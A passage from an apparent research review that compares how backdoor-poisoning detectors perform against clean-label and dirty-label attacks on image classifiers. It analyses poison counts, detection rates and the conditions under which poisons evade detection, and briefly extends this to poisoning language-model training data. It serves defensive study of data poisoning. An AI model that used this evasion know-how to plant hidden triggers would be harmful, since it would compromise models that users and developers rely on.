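| Hidden-trigger, ten pairs of ImageNet classes | 11% | None in eight pairs, 8% and 55% in the others | 56% on average | Not reported |

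These detection rates are hard to judge because Zhao and Lao do not report how many images the detector deleted. In the SIG test, they let their own filter delete the same number of images, and it found 92% of the poisons in one class, so that number was at least 27% of the class. If they followed the original rule of deleting 1.5 images for every poison, it was 45% of the class. Deleting that many images at random would have caught 45% of the poisons, compared with an average of 48% across the ten rates for spectral signatures.

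Nguyen and colleagues report both the share of poisons caught and the share of clean images deleted, and their results with SIG on CIFAR-10 are no better than chance. Spectral signatures caught between 35% and 51% of the poisons, depending on how the researchers chose the images to poison, and deleted 50% of the clean images. SPECTRE caught 36% to 39% and also deleted 50% of the clean images, while activation clustering caught none of the poisons.

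The trigger probably explains much of this, because SIG does not change the image's content and the network gives little weight to its faint wave. Zhao and Lao trained with a wave of strength 20 and raised it to 80 at test time to get the best attack performance. Such a small shift can easily be lost among natural differences in lighting and sharpness between photographs of the same sign.

A weak backdoor is only part of the explanation, because spectral signatures caught a smaller share of the poisons in a stronger attack than in a weaker one. When Nguyen and colleagues put the BadNets patch on correctly labelled images that were hard to classify, the attack worked on about 92% of triggered images. Spectral signatures caught only 58% of the poisons while deleting half of the clean images, and activation clustering again caught none. When they put a faint Hello Kitty picture on randomly chosen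 images instead, the attack worked on only 38% of triggered images, and spectral signatures caught 76% of the poisons.

The detector did better on the label-consistent attacks, at least on the loss-raising versions. The 1.5 rule would delete 60% of the class here, and the detector caught 81% and 70% of the loss-raising poisons, but only 52% of the poisons made with an image generator. Loss-raising adds features of another class, which should also move the poisons away from their own class, so these results fit the explanation Turner and colleagues gave for the attacks' different strengths.

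The large number of poisons may also have weakened the detector. The outlier scores depend on the class mean, which the poisons shift towards themselves. Suppose the clean images and the poisons are normally distributed with the same spread and means four standard deviations apart along the top direction. If poisons make up 5% of the class, the clean mean is 0.2 standard deviations from the class mean and the poisoned mean is 3.8 away. Deleting 1.5 images per poison then removes about 94% of the poisons.

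If poisons make up 40% of the class, those distances become 1.6 and 2.4, and the same rule catches only about 78% of the poisons while deleting nearly half of the clean images. The top direction still points directly at the poisons, but distance from the mean no longer separates the groups well. This would also happen with wrong labels, so a miss at a 40% poison rate is weak evidence about the effect of correct labels.

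Saha and colleagues told the detector which class contained the poisons. That class had 900 images, 100 of them poisons, and they let the detector flag 135. It found none of the poisons in eight of the ten pairs. It found 55 when the target class was "plunger" and 8 when it was "iPod".

Saha and colleagues attribute the misses to poor separation between poisons and clean target images, but that cannot fully account for these numbers. If the poisons had been evenly mixed among the clean images, flagging 135 of 900 images would have caught about 15 poisons by chance. The detector caught none eight times out of ten, so the poisons did leave a trace in the representations, but it consistently gave them lower outlier scores than the clean images. This may be because the attack moves all the poisons towards the same group of triggered source images, which could remove some of the natural variation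 that gives clean images high scores.

### When removing most of the poisons is not enough

In the most successful of the label-consistent tests, spectral signatures removed 81% of 2,000 poisons. About 380 remained, and the attack still worked on 99.7% of triggered images. Turner and colleagues had needed only 75 poisons to exceed 50% success for half of the CIFAR-10 classes, so 380 was far more than the attack required.

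Zhao and Lao also published results that show roughly where this attack breaks down. They ran their own filter on the same poisoned dataset with three different allowances:

| Poisons caught | Poisons left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 88.8% | 224 | 75.0% |
| 94.7% | 107 | 52.9% |
| 97.4% | 52 | 1.6% |

A detector therefore had to catch about 97% of the poisons to stop the attack. The attacker had made this harder by planting many more than necessary, since 500 poisons were enough for the attack to work on 99% of triggered images. If the attacker had planted only 500, a detector could have cut them to the same number, 52, by catching about 90%. The detection rate needed to stop an attack therefore depends on how many extra poisons the attacker plants, which the rate alone does not show.

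A poor detector can strengthen the backdoor by deleting clean images. After spectral signatures removed 52% of the poisons made with an image generator, attack success rose from 83% to 98%. If the detector deleted 3,000 of the 5,000 images in the class, about 960 of the remaining 2,000 were poisons, which would have raised their share from 40% to 48%. Attack success also rose in four of the ten SIG classes. Zhao and Lao suggest that losing clean images may have increased the poisons' share, and that the removed poisons may have mattered less to the attack than the ones left behind.

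Removing only some of the poisons works better when the attack has few more than it needs. In the SIG class where spectral signatures caught 67% of the poisons, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 26%. Sleeper Agent also depends on having many poisons, and Zhao and Lao cut its success rate from 85% to 6% with their own filter, which removed only about half of the poisons.

In a test with physical objects, spectral signatures removed some of the poisons to no effect in one case and clearly succeeded in another. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, trained face-recognition networks to misidentify a person who wears an accessory such as sunglasses. Their poisons were correctly labelled photographs of the target person, without the accessory, that had been faintly altered using the same gradient-matching principle as Sleeper Agent.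 In the test of defences, poisons made up 10% of the target class, and the attack worked 99.7% of the time when no defence was used.

| Detector | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 62.2% | 15.8% | 99.7% |
| SPECTRE | 73.0% | 19.5% | 99.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 97.3% | 19.8% | 0.0% |

Spectral signatures completely stopped a hidden-trigger attack in Dao and colleagues' tests, although the method had found almost none of the hidden-trigger poisons made by Saha and colleagues. The two studies used different data, networks and methods of making poisons, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Dao and colleagues tested the defences on only one pair of people, but their result shows that this detector can stop an attack that uses correct labels and a hidden trigger.

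The abstract nevertheless states that representative defences "cannot defend against CLPBA easily", where CLPBA is the paper's attack. A 2026 follow-up by Dao, Doan and Wong, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, covers 15 defences and is more specific. It reports that spectral signatures and SPECTRE can remove some of the poisons but often delete many clean images too.

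### STRIP

Zhao and Lao used STRIP to score training images. In the label-consistent attack, the entropies of the poisoned images clustered around zero, while those of clean images were spread over a wide range. STRIP therefore detected a clean-label attack by the same signal as dirty-label ones. The attack worked on 99.98% of triggered images, so the network relies heavily on the trigger patch, which evidently survived blending.

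The entropies of SIG poisons mostly overlapped with those of clean images. The training images contained only the weaker wave, and blending weakens it further, so it is unclear whether STRIP would detect the much stronger wave that an attacker might use at deployment. Nguyen and colleagues scored incoming images with the SIG trigger, but did not test the stronger wave. They found similar entropies for triggered and clean images, even though the attack worked on 61% to 81% of the triggered ones.

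STRIP also missed the hidden-trigger poisons, 400 altered pictures of French bulldogs among more than a million ImageNet images. It would almost certainly have missed them whatever their labels, because they contained no trigger. Testing STRIP at deployment on source images with the trigger added would have been more informative, but Zhao and Lao scored only the poisons.

Dao and colleagues ran STRIP on photographs of people wearing the trigger. STRIP flagged none of them, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of photographs without the trigger. Their attack is meant to work for only one person, and Gao and colleagues had already found STRIP unreliable against such source-specific triggers when the poisoned examples were mislabelled.

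### Neural Cleanse

Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class in CIFAR-10 with a SIG backdoor, then ran Neural Cleanse on the trained network. The anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2, as one would expect when the trigger is a wave that covers the whole image. Hayase and colleagues had used a similar wave with wrong labels, but nobody in these studies ran Neural Cleanse on both the clean-label and mislabelled versions.

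The clean-label BadNets attack in the same paper would have been a much better test of Neural Cleanse. It used a small, fixed patch and worked on about 92% of triggered images, which meets the method's main assumptions. If the index had stayed low there too, that would have been surprising evidence against the method, but Nguyen and colleagues reported the Neural Cleanse test only for SIG.

Neural Cleanse also missed the video attack by Zhao and colleagues, although its trigger is a small patch. They had designed the patch to push videos towards the target class even in a network trained on clean data, so the choice of patch explains the miss better than the labels do.

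Neural Cleanse did not succeed in any of these tests, but none of them used an ordinary patch that the network had learned strongly from correctly labelled images. The label-consistent attack would provide such a test, since STRIP's success against it shows that its patch can dominate other content. We cannot infer the outcome of that test from the low index for SIG.

Researchers who propose attacks can also disagree about how easily an attack is detected. Zhao and colleagues describe their video attack as resistant to state-of-the-art detection. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* that STRIP and spectral signatures easily detect its patch, and they present their own trigger as an improvement. They report no test of the video attack to support this.

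### One trigger design with wrong and correct labels

Huang and colleagues tested their own design with both kinds of label, which makes their study the closest of these to a controlled comparison. They use a network trained on clean data to compute a faint pattern for each image, called a positive trigger, that makes the network more likely to choose a given class. In the dirty-label version, they push an image towards a randomly chosen wrong class and give it that label. In the clean-label version, they push an image further towards its own class and keep its label. At test time, they can push any image towards any class, so every class is a target.

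| | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons in the whole dataset | 1% | 10% |
| Attack success on CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Attack success on traffic signs | 85.5% | 39.8% |
| STRIP | Similar entropies for clean and triggered images | The same |
| Spectral signatures | No clear separation | The same |

Wrong labels did not make this attack detectable by either method. Huang and colleagues based these judgements on plots of the scores and gave no detection rates, so a modest difference between the two versions could have gone unnoticed. The versions also differ in the number of poisons, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled version's 1% of the dataset, spread over ten labels, is about 50 poisons per class, while the clean-label version's 10% is about 500. Spectral signatures had found none of 125 mislabelled poisons in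 one of the tests by Hayase and colleagues, so it had little chance of finding 50.

Huang and colleagues also seem to use a version of spectral signatures that differs from the original. They describe computing the top direction from a subset of clean data instead of from the whole suspect class, so the direction follows the natural variation of clean images and the poisons do not affect it. Poisons that are far from the clean images in some other direction would get ordinary scores, whatever their labels.

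The trigger leaves little for either detector to find. In a simpler dirty-label test with one target class, positive triggers already worked on 75% of images in a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, and poisoning raised this to 99.9%. An ordinary BadNets patch went from 0.5% to 99.9%. As with Narcissus, the network can mostly strengthen features it already uses. Each pattern is also computed for one image, so STRIP may destroy its effect by blending in another image.

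Huang and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, but they warn that it does not suit their attack because the trigger is not a patch and more than one class is a target. Both reasons would still apply if the labels were wrong.

Because STRIP and spectral signatures failed on both versions, the comparison cannot measure how much of their signal depends on the label. It shows that some triggers defeat them even when the labels are wrong. Measuring the label's effect would require finding a trigger that the detectors reliably catch when the labels are wrong, then testing the same trigger with the same number of poisons and correct labels.

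## Comparisons of many detectors on both kinds of attack

If a detector's success depended only on whether the labels were correct, it would catch most dirty-label attacks and miss most clean-label ones on the same data and network. Two large comparisons can be used to check this. Qi and colleagues ran eight detectors on 11 attacks in 2022, and Pan and colleagues ran eight on seven attacks in 2023. Both groups mainly used small image classifiers of about 11 million parameters, so their figures describe how the detectors did on the networks of that period. Each group was also promoting its own detector, but that should affect the results for both kinds of attack alike.

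### Eleven attacks on one network

For each attack, Qi and colleagues tried to pick the lowest poison rate at which it still worked well, and they repeated every experiment three times. The table gives the average share of poisons that four detectors found in some of these tests. Two of the attacks are new to this report. Trojan uses a patch optimised to excite particular neurons, and ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image.

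| Attack | Labels | Poisons | STRIP | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | 150 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | Wrong | 150 | 14.0% | 91.8% | 65.6% | 100% |
| Trojan | Wrong | 150 | 100% | 18.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 150 | 100% | 58.7% | 0% | 100% |
| ISSBA | Wrong | 1,000 | 67.4% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
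| SIG | Correct | 1,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| SIG, traffic signs | Correct | About 780 | 51.6% | 61.2% | 80.2% | 39.1% |

All rows but the last are for CIFAR-10. Four of the CIFAR-10 attacks used 150 poisons each, which makes them easier to compare. No detector did so much worse on the label-consistent attack than on the other three that its labels could explain the difference. STRIP found all of the label-consistent poisons but only 14% of the Blend ones. Activation clustering found none of the label-consistent or Trojan poisons. Spectral signatures did worse on the label-consistent attack than on BadNets and Blend, but much better than on Trojan.

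With 1,000 poisons per attack, all four detectors found a larger share of the correctly labelled SIG poisons than of the mislabelled ISSBA ones. Across all 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, their average detection rates were also higher for clean-label attacks. STRIP found on average 99% of the poisons in the two clean-label attacks and 49% in the nine dirty-label ones. The corresponding averages were 79% and 60% for spectral signatures, 50% and 39% for activation clustering, and over 99% and 94% for SPECTRE. The comparison is unfair because three of the dirty-label attacks were designed to evade detectors like these. Without those three, spectral signatures did about equally well on both kinds of attack, and activation clustering did slightly better on dirty-label attacks.

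Some of these averages come from runs with very different results. The 58.7% for spectral signatures on the label-consistent attack has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. After retraining, the attack success rate averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, so the same detector may have stopped the attack in one run and failed in another, even though nothing about the labels had changed.

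The detection rates were also measured at different false-positive rates. Qi and colleagues set STRIP to flag 10% of clean images, while Gao and colleagues had used 1% or less in most of their original tests. In the label-consistent test, STRIP therefore flagged more than 5,000 clean images along with the 150 poisons. This was enough to stop the attack, whose success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.4%, but hardly any of the flagged images were poisons.

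Spectral signatures flagged 29% of the clean images in the SIG test but only 4% in the label-consistent test, because the number of images it flags depends on the number of poisons. It flags one and a half images per poison from every class, which Qi and colleagues capped at half of the class. That came to 15,000 images for SIG, which had 1,000 poisons, and 2,250 for the label-consistent attack, which had 150. The false positive rate was also 29% for ISSBA, which had 1,000 poisons with wrong labels. The detector still did far better than chance on SIG, since it caught 99% of the poisons and deleting 30% of the target class at random would have caught about 30%.

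### Disagreement about SIG

The high detection rates for SIG contradict the test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which spectral signatures did no better than chance on the same attack and dataset, and activation clustering found nothing. The strength of the backdoor does not explain the disagreement, because the attack worked on 80% of triggered images in the tests by Qi and colleagues, within the range that Nguyen and colleagues reported. Training details may matter more. Qi and colleagues note that the choice of network and ordinary data augmentation (small random changes to the training images) can each increase the separation between poisons and clean images. Neither group varied these factors for SIG, so the cause remains unknown.

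On traffic signs, Qi and colleagues themselves got much lower detection rates. Spectral signatures found 61% of the poisons but also deleted half of the clean images, and random deletion on that scale would have caught about half of the poisons. Activation clustering did much better. It found 80% of the poisons while deleting 8% of the clean images, and it cut the attack success rate from 53% to 9%. STRIP found about half of the poisons, but removing them hardly weakened the attack.

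The backdoor was also weaker here than on CIFAR-10, and the poisons probably made up a larger share of their class. They were 2% of the data in both cases, but the traffic-sign collection has 43 classes averaging about 900 images, so 780 poisons would nearly fill an average class.

Wrong labels did not guarantee detection on traffic signs either. WaNet, which warps each image slightly, defeated all four detectors there. Activation clustering and SPECTRE found none of its poisons, STRIP found 10%, and spectral signatures found 54% while again deleting half of the clean images. Detection rates for BadNets on the same data were 97% or more. The gap in detection rates between these two dirty-label attacks is wider than any between SIG and BadNets.

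### Neural Cleanse and a correctly labelled patch

Qi and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a small patch that a network had learned strongly from correctly labelled images, which the tests of single attacks did not do. When Neural Cleanse flagged a class, they used the pattern it recovered to train the network to ignore the trigger. The label-consistent attack worked on 99.8% of triggered images before this procedure and on 1.0% afterwards, with little variation between runs. The procedure changes nothing unless Neural Cleanse flags a class and recovers a pattern whose effect is close enough to the trigger's, so Neural Cleanse must have detected the backdoor.

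This is good evidence that Neural Cleanse does not need wrong labels. It also fits the explanation that the label-consistent attack recreates the effects of a wrong label.

The same method failed against SIG, as expected for a trigger that is a wave covering the whole image. The attack success rate was 80% before and 83% after. WaNet uses wrong labels but also has no small patch to recover, and its success rate fell only from 94% to 91%. Against Blend the rate fell from 94% to 63%, with a standard deviation of 44 points. Instability in the step where Neural Cleanse decides whether a network has a backdoor may explain this wide spread. Wu and colleagues found that step very unstable when they repeated their tests with five random starting points, and the attack success rate stayed high whenever it failed.

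Neural Cleanse sometimes works even when the trigger is spread over the image. The treatment reduced the success rate of ISSBA, which hides its pattern this way, from 100% to 0.5%. The network may respond to a smaller pattern than the one the attacker used, as the face-recognition networks did in the original tests.

### Correct labels outside the target class

Correct labels did weaken the detectors against the comparison's three evasive attacks, which still count as dirty-label. In these attacks, the attacker labels some triggered images as the target class, as usual, and adds others with their correct labels so that the network relies less on the trigger.

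One of them, Adap-Blend, is an evasive version of Blend. Both used 150 mislabelled poisons, and Adap-Blend added 300 triggered images with correct labels.

Detection rates were lower for Adap-Blend than for Blend, falling from 14% to 1% for STRIP, from 92% to 52% for spectral signatures, from 66% to zero for activation clustering, and from 100% to 90% for SPECTRE. The trigger differs somewhat between the two attacks, so the extra images may not account for the whole drop. But the drop fits Qi and colleagues' explanation that the trigger no longer dominates the network's decision. In an ordinary clean-label attack, by contrast, every triggered training image has the target label, so the network doesn't learn to ignore the trigger.

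### How many poisons there are to find

Pan and colleagues state that every earlier detector they tested fails on Narcissus, the attack whose trigger strengthens the features of the target class. Their main comparison uses 25 poisons for Narcissus and between 500 and 5,000 for the other attacks. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of BadNets and Blend poisons, so combining the two sets of results allows a comparison of attacks with equal numbers of poisons. Confusion training, in the last column, is the detector Qi and colleagues proposed. It disrupts the learning of clean images so that mainly poisons still fit their labels.

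| Attack | Labels | Poisons | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | 500 | 93% | 17% | 11% | 100% |
| Blend | Wrong | 500 | 83% | 90% | 17% | 97% |
| ISSBA | Wrong | 500 | 0% | 11% | 69% | 97% |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 500 | 80% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | 500 | 88% | 76% | 63% | 95% |
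| BadNets | Wrong | 25 | 0% | 12% | 24% | 96% |
| Blend | Wrong | 25 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 500 poisons, the two clean-label attacks as a group were no harder to detect than the three dirty-label ones. Spectral signatures did about as well on them as on BadNets and Blend, and found none of the ISSBA poisons. STRIP caught every label-consistent poison but only about one in nine BadNets poisons. Activation clustering caught more than three quarters of the poisons in each clean-label attack, but in only one of the dirty-label attacks.

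STRIP found 63% of the poisons in the Sleeper Agent attack while flagging only 1.2% of clean images, which is surprising because those poisons do not contain the trigger. Perhaps the faint changes that the attacker makes to the poisons act as a pattern themselves and keep the network confident when another image is blended in, though Pan and colleagues do not discuss this. The result means we cannot assume that STRIP will miss poisons just because the training data does not contain the trigger.

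With 25 poisons, the older detectors failed against both clean-label and dirty-label attacks. Spectral signatures missed every Narcissus, BadNets and Blend poison. Activation clustering found three BadNets poisons and none of the others. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, 25 poisons were enough to plant dirty-label backdoors, so an attacker who used wrong labels could have evaded spectral signatures as completely as one who used Narcissus.

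The way Pan and colleagues mark failures makes this easy to overlook. In the experiment that varies the number of poisons, they count a defence as failed if more than 30 poisons remain. With only 25 poisons to begin with, even a detector that finds none cannot fail by this standard. In the main comparison, they judge the same detectors by the attack success rate after retraining, and by that measure the Narcissus results count as failures.

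Narcissus is unusual among clean-label attacks because it works with so few poisons, which is an advantage for an attacker. The attack is designed to use correct labels, but those labels are not what makes 25 poisons hard for spectral signatures to find.

### What confusion training adds

Confusion training gives a clearer sign of a clean-label effect, because it worked on other attacks with equally few poisons. It found 24 of the 25 BadNets poisons and 23 of the 25 Blend poisons, but none of the 25 clean-label Narcissus poisons. In the Narcissus test it flagged 5.5% of the clean images, or about 2,800. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught one or two poisons.

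Pan and colleagues argue that confusion training misses Narcissus because the trigger is entangled with the features of the target class. Confusion training relies on disrupting the link between birds and the label "bird" without disturbing the link between the trigger and that label. The two links are separate when the trigger is a BadNets patch, but with Narcissus, disrupting one probably disrupts the other.

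Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags examples whose loss falls unusually fast, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. It found 18 of the 25 BadNets poisons, six of the Blend poisons and none of the Narcissus poisons. Labels may not account for the whole difference, because the detector found 12 fewer poisons with Blend than with BadNets, when only the trigger changed.

The comparison has the same limitation for confusion training, since Narcissus differs from BadNets in its trigger as well as its labels. A useful control, which Pan and colleagues did not run, would put the Narcissus pattern on 25 pictures of other classes and label them "bird". If confusion training found those pictures, the correct labels would explain why it missed Narcissus, and if it did not, the trigger would. Giving 25 BadNets poisons correct labels would not be a useful control, because Zeng and colleagues found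 that such an attack hardly works.

Confusion training can also score zero because it first selects classes that seem likely to contain poisons and then searches only those. If it doesn't select the poisoned class, it finds nothing, however easy the poisons would have been to recognise. This may have happened with Blend, a dirty-label attack, in one of the fine-tuning tests, where confusion training flagged no images.

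Confusion training found at least 95% of the poisons on the six attacks other than Narcissus in the main comparison. Those six include the label-consistent attack and Sleeper Agent, so correct labels alone do not defeat the method. The same group's detector, also called ASSET, trains a network to respond differently to trusted and suspect data. It found 23 of the 25 Narcissus poisons, so they do leave a signal, though older detectors miss it.

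### Disagreement between the two comparisons

The comparisons by Qi and colleagues and Pan and colleagues often disagree about the same detector and attack. STRIP found all of 150 BadNets poisons in Qi and colleagues' study, but only 11% of 500 in Pan and colleagues' study. A stricter threshold in the second study is unlikely to explain the difference. With 2,500 BadNets poisons in that study, STRIP flagged 11.5% of clean images, slightly more than in Qi and colleagues' study, and still found only 25% of the poisons. With 10,000 poisons, it found 97%. The difference between the studies could come from the patch, the training or how each group adapted STRIP to training data.

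Activation clustering shows the opposite discrepancy on the label-consistent attack. It found none of the 150 poisons in one study and 91% of the 500 in another. The larger number may have helped the clustering algorithm separate them, though the studies also differ in other ways. Depending on which result they saw, a researcher who saw only one might conclude that correct labels defeat activation clustering or that they make no difference.

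Some figures within each study are also hard to reconcile. Pan and colleagues report that SPECTRE removed 99.8% of the label-consistent poisons, leaving one out of 500, yet the attack worked on 100% of triggered images after retraining. One poison should not be enough to cause that, so the figures may contain an error, and neither is reliable evidence about SPECTRE.

Qi and colleagues' results contain a contradiction in the other direction. Activation clustering removed none of the Trojan poisons, yet the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. These possible errors matter more to anyone citing a single table cell than to the overall pattern.

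### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Pan and colleagues also tested detection during fine-tuning, in which a defender adapts a pretrained network to a smaller dataset. They compared BadNets with Sleeper Agent when retraining every layer, and Blend with the hidden-trigger attack when retraining only the last one. The dirty-label attacks (BadNets and Blend) poisoned 20% of the fine-tuning data, and the clean-label attacks (Sleeper Agent and hidden-trigger) poisoned 5%.

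With every layer retrained on CIFAR-10, two of the three older detectors did worse on the clean-label attack, Sleeper Agent, than on BadNets. Spectral signatures found 82% of the BadNets poisons and 39% of the Sleeper Agent ones, and STRIP found 92% and 26%. Activation clustering did better on Sleeper Agent, finding 57% of the poisons compared with 22% for BadNets. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, all three detectors found a smaller share of the Sleeper Agent poisons than of the BadNets ones, and STRIP found no Sleeper Agent poisons.

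When they retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found more of the clean-label poisons, detecting 54% of the hidden-trigger poisons and 12% of the Blend ones. Activation clustering found 42% of the hidden-trigger poisons and 1% of the Blend ones. STRIP found fewer of the hidden-trigger poisons than of the Blend ones on CIFAR-10 (36% compared with 67%), but more on STL-10 (71% compared with 53%).

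Correct labels therefore had no consistent effect in these tests, and even a consistent effect would have been hard to interpret because the poison rates differed. Starting from pretrained weights seems to have mattered more. For Sleeper Agent, the detection rate of spectral signatures was 88% when the network was trained from scratch, 39% when a pretrained network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and 11% when it was fine-tuned on STL-10. For BadNets, the corresponding rates were 96%, 82% and 54%. Pan and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned features that suit the new task, so it changes less during fine-tuning and the poisons stay closer to the clean examples. This agrees with the theory of spectral signatures, in which detection depends on how far the poisons are from the clean examples.

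Removing a smaller share of the poisons sometimes weakened an attack more. The spectral signatures method removed 82% of the BadNets poisons from the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning data, but the attack barely changed and still worked on 97% of triggered images. The method removed only 54% of the hidden-trigger poisons, yet that attack's success rate fell from 56% to 17%, probably because it had fewer poisons beyond the number it needed to work.

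### The 2025 review

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues added more than 3,000 new experiments to their review of defence papers. BadNets and Blend are the most commonly tested attacks in the papers they reviewed. SIG, a clean-label attack, is also among the five most popular, but it is old and, as the comparisons above show, not always difficult to detect.

The new experiments cover 16 defences on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Four of the five attacks are dirty-label, and the fifth, Narcissus, is clean-label. Without a defence, Narcissus worked on 47% to 84% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, depending on the network. It worked on less than 0.2% of the digits and less than 2% of the ImageNet images, so only the CIFAR-100 results are useful for judging whether the defences detect it.

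Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors of backdoored models, Unicorn and BAN. These detectors could detect successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. AdvDoor uses wrong labels, as BadNets does, but its trigger is a pattern computed to mislead a network on any image rather than a simple patch. Narcissus also uses a computed pattern, but with correct labels. Since the detectors could find AdvDoor backdoors, an optimised trigger is not enough by itself to evade them.

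The difference in labels may explain the different results for the two attacks, but they also differ in other ways. AdvDoor's backdoors were stronger, working on at least 96% of triggered CIFAR-100 images. An AdvDoor attacker could also poison up to 20% of the data, while a Narcissus attacker was limited to 1%. AdvDoor's pattern pushes images away from their own class, while Narcissus's strengthens the features of the target class. The result agrees with confusion training's failure to detect Narcissus, but both comparisons have the same weakness, because Narcissus differs from the dirty-label attack in more than its labels.

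Defences that try to remove a backdoor also worked poorly against Narcissus on CIFAR-100. Undefended networks classified between 72% and 91% of clean images correctly. Two of the defences could reduce simpler attacks to 1% success or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. The methods that reduced Narcissus the most left clean accuracy below 10%. The best compromise left the attack working on about 22% of triggered images, with a clean accuracy of 53%.

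Spectral signatures did badly in these experiments, but mostly for reasons unrelated to correct labels. Averaged over the attacks and networks on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after this defence was 41% when poisons made up 0.5% of the data, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Narcissus could not be run at the two highest rates, so the detector's worst results come entirely from attacks with wrong labels.

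The defence probably failed because poisons outnumbered clean images in the target class, so the poisons lay close to the class mean and the clean images became the outliers. A class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images. If an attacker with one target class poisons 5% of the dataset, that class receives 2,500 poisons, or about five for every clean image. At 20%, the ratio is about 20 to one. The same problem arises on ImageNet, where even the lowest poison rate puts several thousand poisons into a class of about 1,300 images. Attacks there still succeeded on 84% to 98% of triggered images after the defence.

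Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings. They argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably underestimates several defences. They also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times with each defence, and the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of them. That attack used wrong labels, so the variation is not limited to clean-label tests, and a difference between two single runs is weak evidence about either kind of attack.

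### Physical objects with wrong labels

Detectors can also miss a dirty-label attack whose trigger is plainly visible. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They labelled photographs showing one of the objects as a chosen target person, then used them to fine-tune pretrained face-recognition networks. With 25% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on one of the networks at least 98% of the time for six of the seven objects. It succeeded only 69% of the time with earrings, because the network relied less on the edge of the face.

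Wenger and colleagues tried spectral signatures, activation clustering, STRIP and Neural Cleanse, and none of the four performed as expected. The researchers attribute this to the detectors' shared assumption that poisoned and clean inputs cause different behaviour inside the network. Real sunglasses in a photograph seem to cause less of a difference than a digital square does. Every poisoned image was labelled with the wrong person's name, so the detectors fell short even on mislabelled data.

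The number of poisons probably contributed here too. The clean training set had about 430 photographs, or about 43 per person. Poisoning 25% of the combined data would add about 140 photographs, all with the target person's label, and these would make up roughly three quarters of that class. Even at 15%, the lowest share that Wenger and colleagues recommend to an attacker, poisons would outnumber the clean photographs in that class. Methods that look for a minority within a class would probably fail under those conditions with any trigger.

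Spectral signatures completely stopped Dao and colleagues' clean-label physical attack. However, the poisons made up only 10% of the target class, and the datasets and poisoning methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

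## Tests on training data without class labels

Spectral signatures and activation clustering search one class at a time, so they need class labels, even if some are wrong. Many models now learn from data without class labels. Image networks can train on photographs alone or with captions, and language models train on prompts paired with written responses.

An unlabelled photograph cannot be mislabelled. A caption or response can contradict its photograph or prompt, much as a wrong label would. But a caption or response can also be correct and still serve the attacker, as when a program meets the prompt's requirements but contains a security hole.

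### Images with no labels

In self-supervised training, a network learns from images without class labels. One common method, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the copies similar representations and other images different ones. The developer then trains a final layer on a smaller set of labelled images.

Pan and colleagues tested detection in this setting on CIFAR-10. Their attacker can alter only the unlabelled images and, as in a clean-label attack, puts the trigger on pictures that already show the target class. If the target class is birds and the network learns to represent any image with the trigger much as it represents birds, the last layer will classify that image as a bird, even though no labelled image contained the trigger.

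Pan and colleagues ran the older detectors on representations from the self-supervised network, searching the whole dataset at once instead of class by class. They left out STRIP and confusion training because they considered both dependent on labels, although STRIP needs class probabilities rather than training labels. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each detector found. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations among a network's activations, and CTRL is an attack that hides a faint trigger in an image's frequencies.

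| Detector | Checkerboard trigger | Coloured square | CTRL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Activation clustering | 6.7% | 9.9% | 36.8% | 17.8% |
| Beatrix | 0.9% | 2.8% | 73.4% | 25.7% |
| ASSET | 91.5% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 95.0% |

The averages may understate how well the older detectors work, because two of the three attacks, the checkerboard and the square, each succeeded on fewer than 10% of triggered images even with half of the target class poisoned. CTRL is a better test because it succeeded on 81% with only a tenth of the class poisoned. Spectral signatures had no effect on that figure, but activation clustering cut it to 37% and Beatrix cut it to 17%. Clustering also deleted 21% of the clean images.

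ASSET, Pan and colleagues' own detector, found more than 90% of the poisons in both of the other two attacks, so the weakness of those attacks does not fully explain the older detectors' poor results. However, ASSET used 1,000 trusted images, which spectral signatures and activation clustering do not use.

Spectral signatures did much worse than chance on the checkerboard. Its false positive rate implies that it deleted about 3,750 of the 50,000 images, only two of which were among the 2,500 poisons. Deleting the same number at random would have caught about 188. This may be because the method searched all ten classes together. The direction of greatest variation across the whole dataset probably reflects differences between kinds of photographs, such as animals and vehicles, so poisons from a single class would score highly only if that class lay at one extreme.

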